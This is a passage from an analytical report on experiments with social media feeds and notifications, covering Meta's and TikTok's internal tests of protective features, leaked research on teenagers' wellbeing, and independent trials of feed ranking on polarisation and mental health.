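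Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction in steps. Like every other reaction emoji, it started at five points, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that staff suspected early on that this would favour controversial posts. Facebook cut all the reactions to four points in 2018, later reduced "angry" to 1.5, and planned to set it to zero around October 2020. The staff who proposed zero had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Nieman Lab (2021) reported from the leaked papers that after this last step, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

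### Sending fewer notifications

In a post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, Meta's data scientists describe sending a group of Facebook users only a few notifications for a year. Visits fell at first, so this protection appeared to hurt growth considerably. Visits then recovered gradually, and by the end of the year the group was using Facebook more. The data scientists attribute this to satisfaction, saying that people whom Facebook interrupted less often opened it more of their own accord.

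The company published this result itself, and the result is favourable to it. The finding is still credible because it resembles the delayed reversals at Facebook and YouTube that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Instagram achieved a similar result with a different method. A system that sends notifications to the people most likely to tap on them wastes many, because keen users would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one person opens Instagram on 90% of days without a notification and on 92% with one, while another goes from 20% to 35%. The notification adds two percentage points for the first person and fifteen for the second, even if the first taps on far more notifications. Meta (2022) trained a model to estimate this difference and sent notifications to people for whom it was large. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

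Users benefit from fewer pointless interruptions. But this method keeps the notifications that change behaviour most, and the people they affect most may include some who are trying to use Instagram less. To protect those people, a company would have to identify them and accept fewer visits from them.

### Hiding like counts

Instagram's test of hiding like counts, which staff called Project Daisy, measured more directly how a protective change affected use. In the prototype, people could see how many likes their own posts had received but not the counts on other people's. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center that draws on the leaked internal documents, reports that the change reduced measures of revenue, advertising and engagement. It also reports that the change made likes matter less to teenagers and improved their wellbeing.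 The documents also suggest that Meta hoped the project would improve its reputation.

A slide that staff showed Zuckerberg in 2020 gives a less favourable result. Screenagers quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of it: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because hiding likes could make people care less about them without changing how they rate their lives overall, which depends on school, family and much else. The slide is therefore weak evidence that hiding likes did nothing, but it is a reason not to claim that the test proved a large benefit.

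Instagram let users decide whether to hide like counts. Mosseri, by then its head, said in April 2021 that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see the counts "to track what's popular" (Fortune, 2021). The company repeated this when it gave everyone the option, in a statement that appears in Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. Users' preferences probably did differ, but the fall in revenue and engagement may also have influenced the decision, and neither explanation mentioned it.

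An optional safety feature protects few people if few turn it on. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts people to stop after they have scrolled for a while. When it launched in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on had kept it on. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, he acknowledged that the share of all teenagers using it had been in the low single digits, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Both figures can be accurate because the first covers only teenagers who turned the feature on. If 3% of teenagers turn it on and 90% of those keep it on, it reaches 2.7% of all teenagers.

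Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want" the feature, but that Instagram had gone ahead anyway. Low take-up is consistent with his claim, but teenagers may also never have found the setting. Instagram has since made the feature the default for teenagers (Associated Press, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026). The settlement that ended the trial also requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, and only a supervising parent can change the setting, according to PPC Land (2026).

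### Cosmetic-surgery filters and private accounts

In 2019, Instagram removed filters that reshape a face in ways only surgery or extreme make-up could achieve while it reviewed its policy. It later allowed them again. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers showed that one executive had urged a ban because of the risk of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people become preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their looks. Zuckerberg testified that an outright ban would have been "overbearing", Quartz reported. He treated the matter as one of expression and choice, so he was defending a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof rather than the result of a product test.

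US states had raised the decision in their 2023 lawsuit against Meta. Axios asked Meta about the internal discussions for *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023), but Meta did not answer the specific questions. That October, after the states first sued, Meta had said it had already introduced over 30 tools to support teenagers and their families. In the 2026 settlement, it agreed to disable the filters for teenagers. According to the Free Speech Center, Meta said this made sense whether or not its competitors did the same. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier refusal, except that the settlement, unlike an outright ban, still lets adults use the filters.

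Only approved followers can see a private account's posts, so strangers have a harder time finding and contacting its owner. The owner also gets fewer followers and likes, and so has less reason to come back. In a brief that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs in the federal litigation against Meta alleged that its researchers had recommended private accounts for all teenagers in 2019. According to the brief, Meta asked its growth team how this would affect user numbers, the team had estimated by 2020 that Meta would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, and Meta did not make the change at that point.

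Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in July 2021 and extended the default to older teenagers with Teen Accounts in September 2024. Meta said the brief relied on selected quotations and gave a misleading picture. The 1.5 million figure is a forecast that may have been too high, and lawyers chose the passages around it. Meta's 2021 announcement said that eight out of ten teenagers in its tests accepted the private setting when they signed up. Very few people may use a protective setting if they have to look for it, even if most would accept it as the default.

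### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok tested a prompt that appears by default after a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. The teenager can continue by entering a passcode. Average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a drop of 1.4%. The figures come from internal documents that Kentucky's attorney general quoted in a lawsuit, and they became public in 2024 because of faulty redaction.

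According to the complaint, TikTok did not count reduced screen time as a measure of success. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reported that the first of its three measures was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have been about eleven minutes, leaving the average at 98 minutes, still well above the hour that the prompt was supposed to encourage.

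TikTok replied that the complaint took misleading quotations and outdated documents out of context. Context could matter for the 10% threshold, since "revisit" may mean "examine" rather than "weaken", and a company might reasonably want to examine any change with so large an effect. Context seems less likely to justify using press coverage to measure whether a time limit works. The drop may have been small because most teenagers wanted to keep watching, or because entering a passcode they knew by heart interrupted them too little to make them stop and decide.

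### Targets for time spent

Zuckerberg testified at the Los Angeles trial on 18 February 2026 (Ortutay, 2026). He acknowledged that he had set a goal in 2015 of raising the average time people spent on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Los Angeles Trial*. He said the company's teams later dropped such goals and concentrated on "utility and value". His account does not date this change. The closest public evidence is from January 2018, when he changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact, and Mosseri said Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time.

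The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced internal documents that suggested otherwise. One from 2022 listed "milestones" for Instagram's average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. In another, Mosseri wrote that his "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok in time spent, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Lanier compared these with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent, the Daily Journal reported. Zuckerberg denied misleading anyone. He described time spent as a proxy for whether people found Instagram valuable and as a way to compare it with competitors.

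The milestones may have been forecasts of how much people would use the products, which any large company makes, or targets by which managers judged teams or proposals. They do not by themselves show which, and lawyers selected them from a very large collection of documents. Mosseri's stretch goal is harder to read as a forecast. Dropping a target for time would not have stopped the company optimising for engagement, because the 2018 ranking replaced time with comments and reshares, and Zuckerberg protected that measure in 2020.

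The comparison with TikTok also helps explain why a company might hesitate to act alone. When Meta (2026) announced the August settlement, it argued that limits on teenagers' time would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. A company that accepts a limit obviously benefits if its rivals are bound by it as well. But Ichihashi and Kim's model gives the argument some support, because platforms that compete for scarce attention can all earn more under a common cap, while none gains by limiting use alone.

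### What a short test cannot show

Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two. Suppose sending fewer notifications immediately reduces visits by 2% relative to a comparison group, but visits then rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. The loss disappears after 20 weeks, and after a year visits are 3.2% higher than in the comparison group. A two-week test would record only a loss of nearly 2%. Running the test for longer, as Meta did with its notification experiment, solves this problem, but the team has to accept worse results in the meantime.

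Running an A/B test for longer does not solve the problem that arose with MSI. A/B tests rely on the assumption that a change given to one group does not affect the other. If Facebook gives a new ranking to 1% of users, a political party still reaches 99% of its audience under the old rules, so it has no reason to write angrier posts until everyone has the new ranking. Even if Facebook then keeps a small group on the old ranking for years, that group receives the angrier posts too, so both groups could be much worse off while the difference between them stays small.

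To detect such an effect, a company has to compare whole communities that have little contact with each other, such as countries or language groups, after changing the ranking in some of them. There are far fewer such communities than users, and they differ in many other ways, so the results are much less precise. A comparison of users also leaves out people who don't use the product but are still affected by it, such as voters who never open Facebook but live through a campaign that a party designed for it.

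A company can also run a test for long enough, on the right groups, and still measure the wrong thing. The main benefit of a private account is preventing adult strangers from contacting a child. Such contact is rare in any two-week period and children often do not report it, while lost followers and visits show up the same day. TikTok's test of its prompt recorded minutes of use, so a teenager who stopped at eleven at night instead of midnight and watched for an extra hour the next afternoon would have appeared unchanged.

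## What independent experiments on social media feeds found

Academic researchers have independently tested how feeds affect people, and they can publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. Few have access to a platform's ranking system, so many ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can record or change a web page on the user's own computer. The extension lets researchers reorder or hide posts without the company's help, but only on desktop computers, not in phone apps.

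### What Twitter's ranking added

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set is a *chronological feed*, which does not use the platform's predictions. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) is small and 0.5 is medium.

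| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents, or to the reader's own side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
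| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use is consistent with people staying longer even though they wanted the ranking's political tweets less. But users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the finding counts more against how Twitter ranked political tweets than against ranking in general.

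The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mostly because it included fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed less angry but also show them fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues avoided most of this reduction in opposing views by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, though a pool of about twenty tweets is a poor guide to what a platform could do with thousands.

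### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

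The same project tested other changes. Removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no significant effect on polarisation, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in the 2020 Election*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect from removing political adverts for six weeks. Meta's critics had expected larger effects, and the results seriously weaken the claim that feed ranking by itself divides people.

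A later trial suggests why switching an algorithm off might reveal little. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the trial, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

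People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, by 0.14 SD on an index of engagement, and their views on policy and current news became more conservative, by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving the other way had no detectable effect on attitudes, and the 0.06 SD fall in engagement could have been due to chance. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty, their hostility to the other party or their wellbeing.

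Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts. Posts from those accounts then kept appearing in a chronological feed. If that is right, the chronological feeds in the 2020 study still reflected years of the algorithm's influence on whom people followed. The same could happen with the non-personalised feed that Meta must offer teenagers.

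Another possible explanation is that people who had already chosen a chronological feed differ from the majority in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The estimates for switching the algorithm on are also based on only about 1,200 people.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching to a chronological feed changes the whole feed at once, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the position of one kind of post. A browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds. The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024,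 with no changes to the feed in the first three days, and 1,256 US users of X completed it.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts far down the feed made these feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the comparison group, and adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of the rise in US partisan hostility. This comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because it implies a rise of only about 0.7 degrees a year. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

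People also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while reading the calmer feed. The difference in emotions was no longer significant in the survey after the trial.

Less hostile feeds appear to reduce use slightly. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in use, but *Science* published a revised version in November 2025. ScienceBlog reports that, in the revised version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

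The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, ran a longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, its organisers gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The resulting paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that polarisation fell by an average of 0.03 SD, a very small effect. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the title is true of the three platforms together but not of each one. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes one of the researchers, Jonathan Stray, as saying, "No, we don't know why we see this particular pattern." Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed came as a relief.

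### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured how much engagement a platform would lose by hiding toxic content. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube if software predicted that at least three in ten people would find them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The trial had 742 participants, and over six weeks the extension hid about 7% of what the treated group would otherwise have seen.

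An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. The treated group saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 minutes more each day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform cleans up its feed, its users may therefore shift their time to rival platforms without spending less time on social media overall.

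In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that toxic posts made people 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to reread similar neutral ones, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. Swearing had no such effect, and people found it more entertaining. Posts that draw the same extra clicks can therefore differ in whether readers are glad to have seen them.

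Filtering offensive content doesn't always make people use a platform less. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. One filtered comments that users had reported, and the other used software to filter posts and comments in the newsfeed. The filters made offensive content less visible but didn't change how often people visited, joined conversations or wrote offensive things.

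The browser trial, by contrast, found that people wrote posts and comments that were 25% to 30% less toxic when they saw less toxicity. Its participants were heavy desktop users, recruited mostly through adverts on Twitter, and quarrels may matter more to them than to people who use social media for practical tasks. Another large experiment, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), found that users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts, and less because their sharing habits changed.

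The most surprising result is that people's mental health got worse when researchers hid toxic posts from them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested this on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-week trial with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD relative to the comparison group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Experiments in which people leave a platform have tended to find small improvements in mental health.

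Hiding toxic posts raised loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen, non-toxic content had no effect, so a disrupted feed doesn't explain the result. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users than by celebrities and organisations. The researchers infer that people also learn what those around them care about from an acquaintance's angry post, and feel more alone when it is hidden. This is one fairly small trial with an unexpected result and it needs repeating, but it is still a good reason to measure how users feel after a protective change, because the expected improvement may not happen.

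### A sleep campaign that increased night-time use

In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + fixed bonus

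The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the bonus. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

The bonus didn't guarantee that a campaign clip would appear in a person's feed. About 18% of the treated group received one, compared with 2% of the others. If the campaign affected only the extra 16% who received a clip, it increased their use of the app by about 13.5% overall and 93% at night.

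Luo and colleagues explain the increase by what the recommender system learned:

1. The system estimates each user's tastes from what that person has watched. For some users, its estimate of their interest in celebrity videos was too low.
2. It therefore rarely showed them such videos. They had few chances to watch one, so their behaviour gave the system little reason to correct the estimate.
3. The bonus pushed a celebrity clip into the feed in place of another video.
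4. Some users responded to the clip, and their responses became new training data. A response could count as interest in celebrities even though the clip was telling the viewer to stop watching.
5. When the system next updated its estimates, it gave these users more celebrity videos and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch.
6. The bonus ended, but the new estimates remained. The feed now suited these users better, so they watched for longer.

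The contents of the feeds fit this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of videos about games rose by 3.9% and the share about anime by 2.5%, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same, as did use among people who never opened the app at night.

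The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because the researchers inferred the system's update from the feeds rather than observing it directly. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than the share of games. The theory also predicts larger changes for users whose tastes the system had estimated with less certainty, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The clips may also have worked partly as adverts for the platform.

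A guardrail on night-time use would have detected the problem in the first week, whatever caused it. The study did not measure sleep, so it cannot show how much sleep people lost to the extra viewing.

### Why the results differ

Most of these trials changed how much people used a platform, but few changed what they thought. This is partly because software records use to the second, while researchers usually measure political attitudes with a few survey questions. Feeds also affect use directly, but they are only one influence on political attitudes, along with family, work and the news.

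The results also depend on when researchers ask. Milli's participants reported their reactions to each tweet as they read it, whereas the 2020 study asked about general attitudes after weeks of ordinary life. A tweet can make someone briefly angry without changing their politics, and in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, the effect on anger had faded by the final survey.

The experiments also changed the feed in different ways. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more political and untrustworthy material, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled each other out. Reordering only hostile posts avoids that problem. The results can also depend on which attitudes a study measures. The X trial moved opinions about current events, which are easier to shift than party loyalty.

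Like Facebook's A/B tests, all these trials changed only some people's feeds, so they could not detect whether a new ranking would change what authors write. They could therefore understate the effect of ranking. The treatment can also affect the comparison group. If the Chinese platform's system learned from the treated users and applied some of what it learned to everyone, the sleep campaign's true effect was larger than measured.

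The longest feed change lasted six months, and most lasted weeks. The US trials relied on adult volunteers, whose average age was about 50 in the seven-week trial on X. Apart from the trial that measured anxiety and depression, they mainly studied political attitudes and platform use. They therefore provide little evidence about whether engagement ranking harms a fourteen-year-old's sleep, body image or mood.

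## What company research found about harm to adolescents

Social media companies can study teenagers in ways that outsiders cannot, by surveying a random sample of their own users, looking up which posts each user saw, and withholding a new feature from some users to see what changes. Most of the studies that have become public are Meta's. They range from focus groups with 40 teenagers to a survey of nearly a quarter of a million users.

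### The Instagram slides

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from the internal research that Haugen had taken. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, as Meta was then called, responded by releasing two of the slide decks with its own notes on each slide.

The "one in three" is not a share of all teenage girls. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how the researchers arrived at it:

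1. They asked Instagram users in six countries about six difficult experiences, drawn at random from a list of 22. The question was whether the person had been through each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else.
2. If someone said yes to any of them, the survey picked one and asked more about it.
3. One follow-up question was whether Instagram had made the experience better, made it worse or had no impact.

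The denominator is therefore the teenage girls who reported a body-image problem in the past month and then got the follow-up questions. There were fewer than 150 of them across all six countries. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, and Facebook adds that this sample was not representative. If half of all teenage girls had such a problem that month, a third of those girls would be one in six of all teenage girls. The Journal described the slide as being about girls "who experience the issues", but the slide's headline left out that qualification.

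Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, gave the company's reply as its head of research. On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Among boys this was true of all 12. She gave these figures for girls:

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
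|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about one in three |

This is a fair answer to the claim that Instagram is "toxic" for teenage girls in general. But it depends on the same small samples, and Facebook warns in its own notes that the answers cannot establish what Instagram caused. A lonely girl may credit Instagram with keeping her company without knowing how lonely she would have been otherwise. A benefit to some girls also doesn't cancel harm to others. The result for body image differs from the others by about 20 percentage points, which is hard to explain by chance even with so few respondents.

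The second deck, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", combined two studies. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens* describes one as focus groups with 40 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles. The other was a survey of 1,296 teenagers in the US and 1,309 in the UK. The Journal reported from this deck that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

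According to Facebook, the researchers had calculated those percentages using only the teenagers who said that at least one of their problems had started on Instagram. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16 said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. Facebook gives this as about 1%, but it is 0.6% if the 16 come from both countries.

Some of the slides gave the focus groups too much weight. According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". But the researchers had recruited teenagers who were already struggling, and the moderators' guide included a direct question about how social media could make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have blamed Instagram before they were asked that question, but the slide is still poor evidence of what teenagers in general believe.

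Other results hold up despite the company's criticism. In its notes, Facebook suggested that a more accurate headline for one slide would be that roughly a third of teens want help controlling their time on the app. In the first deck, about 30% of the users who reported "problematic use" said that Instagram made it worse. Both results fit the models in which people stay longer than they would like, though neither measures how much longer.

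*The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a psychologist's commentary from Digital Wellbeing, concludes that the company's slides are not a "smoking gun". The slides do not establish that Instagram caused harm, but they are better evidence of what the company's staff knew. By March 2020, researchers had reported on an internal message board that, by the girls' own account, Instagram deepened existing unhappiness about body image for 32% of teenage girls.

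### The 2021 survey of bad experiences

Instagram's researchers ran a much larger survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), from 27 June to 8 July 2021. The results later became a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). The sample was random, and *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group CCDH, gives its size as almost 240,000 users. Each person answered questions about five problems, drawn at random from 22. For each problem, they could say whether it had happened to them in the past week, longer ago or never.

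| Experience on Instagram | Share who reported it in the past seven days |
|---|---|
| Receiving unwanted sexual advances | 13% of users aged 13 to 15; 11.9% of all users |
| Being the target of bullying | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 |
| Seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to | 6.7% of all users |
| Feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts | 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys aged 13 to 15; 19.2% of all users |
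| At least one of the five problems in the person's survey | 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15; 57.3% of those aged 16 and 17; 51.6% of all users |

The researchers found that younger people generally reported each problem more often than older people did. The youngest group, aged 13 to 15, had the highest rates for 8 of the 22 problems.

The survey's wording affects what these rates mean. Bullying included insults and disrespect as well as threats. The survey did not define unwanted sexual advances, as Meta's spokesman Andy Stone has pointed out, so one respondent may have meant a clumsy compliment and another a demand for nude photographs.

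CCDH presents the bottom row of the table as the share of young people who experienced at least one "harm", but the 22 problems include too many adverts, app crashes and too few people seeing one's posts. On the other hand, each person answered questions about only five problems, so the share who had any of the 22 must have been higher than the row shows.

The results by age may also be too low. The age question came last, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. Those who reported a recent problem first had to answer a series of questions about it, so they had more chances to give up.

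Young teenagers reported unwanted advances at a rate only slightly above that for all users. The figure is serious because it means children as young as 13 were getting much the same treatment as adults. Of all the users who reported advances, 68.6% had received them in direct messages, and 93.8% said they came from someone they did not know. Private accounts are meant to reduce this kind of contact. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in the month the survey closed, so we can learn little from the results about whether that helped.

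The survey also suggests that a company watching only its usage figures could miss some harms. Of the people who felt worse about themselves, 56% said it had discouraged them from posting, and more than half had closed the app, so the company might notice a drop in use. But unwanted advances were among the problems that discouraged posting least, so the company would see little sign of them in those figures.

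BEEF also included an experiment. Instagram had kept a "holdout" group of users on a version without the changes that its wellbeing teams made in the first half of 2021. The researchers surveyed this group alongside other users, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users who had the changes reported fewer disturbing violent images and less trouble posting pictures, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. The other problems compared did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the changes may have needed more than six months to take effect, but the experiment is better evidence about Instagram's protections than a count of how many it had introduced.

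### Béjar's warning to executives

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about what the research had found. Haugen testified before Congress the same day, Fortune (2023) reported.

In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told the Senate that 51% of Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad experience on the platform in any given week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of the reports led to its removal. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and one would get the content removed. The 51% matches the overall result of BEEF. If it came from that survey, it includes crashes and excessive adverts, which nobody would report as harmful content, so the gap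 between the number of users harmed and the number helped was smaller than this calculation suggests.

His early figures for users aged 13 to 15 were also too high. The first analysis found that 24.4% had received unwanted advances within a week, which the research team later revised to 13%. He also quoted 21.8% for bullying and 39.4% for negative comparison, well above the rates for either boys or girls in the court exhibit. The problem is serious even by the later figures, which anyone quoting the testimony should use instead.

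Béjar objected mainly to what Meta chose to measure. He said that when critics raise a harm, Meta tends to respond by citing its *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In 2021, according to CCDH, a senior executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05% of views. In the BEEF survey, 25.3% of Instagram users said they had seen people discriminate against others in the past week.

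These figures come from different apps, but both could be true of the same one, because many users can encounter hate speech even when it makes up a tiny share of posts. If each post has a one in 2,000 chance of being hate speech, someone who sees 600 posts in a week has a 26% chance of seeing hate speech at least once. Prevalence also excludes anything that the rules allow. Béjar recalled that well over 90% of the problems people reported in his first period at Facebook did not technically violate its policies. In half of the incidents that teenagers found most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers.

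He told the Senate that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". The company did closely measure the commercial value of young users. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), from school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, quotes an internal estimate that someone who joined Facebook at 13 had a lifetime value of about $350. Those who joined later in their teens were worth less because they were less likely to stay.

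By Béjar's account, the email achieved little. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received unwanted advances. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg did not reply. Béjar said in 2023 that he had since watched executives do "essentially nothing". He gave this account under oath and is well placed to know who replied, but he had left the company and could not see everything it did afterwards.

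Béjar repeated his criticisms as a witness at the Oakland trial in August 2026. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began and admitted no wrongdoing. The jury therefore never ruled on Béjar's criticisms.

### Project Mercury

Surveys of this kind record what people say happened to them, so they cannot establish how Instagram or Facebook affected their mental health. To test that, a company has to change people's use of the platforms and measure the effects. Meta tried this in 2020 in Project Mercury, working with the survey firm Nielsen.

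Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) carries a Reuters report on the school districts' claims. The districts allege that people in Meta's research who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and that Meta then ended the work instead of publishing it.

Meta says the study's methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*. Internally, staff suspected that the "media narrative" about Facebook had influenced participants' answers. This concern is reasonable because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Independent studies of this kind have the same weakness, since researchers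 cannot hide from participants that they have stopped using a social network.

Some Meta employees thought the result was valid. Firstpost quotes one as writing, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy-face emoji. Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that had hidden evidence of harm.

The first employee defended the result for social comparison, one of the four feelings in the districts' summary and the one that an app full of other people's news is most likely to affect. The reported finding also gives only the direction of the change, not its size. It could describe a fall in loneliness too small for anyone to notice or one that brings someone out of depression.

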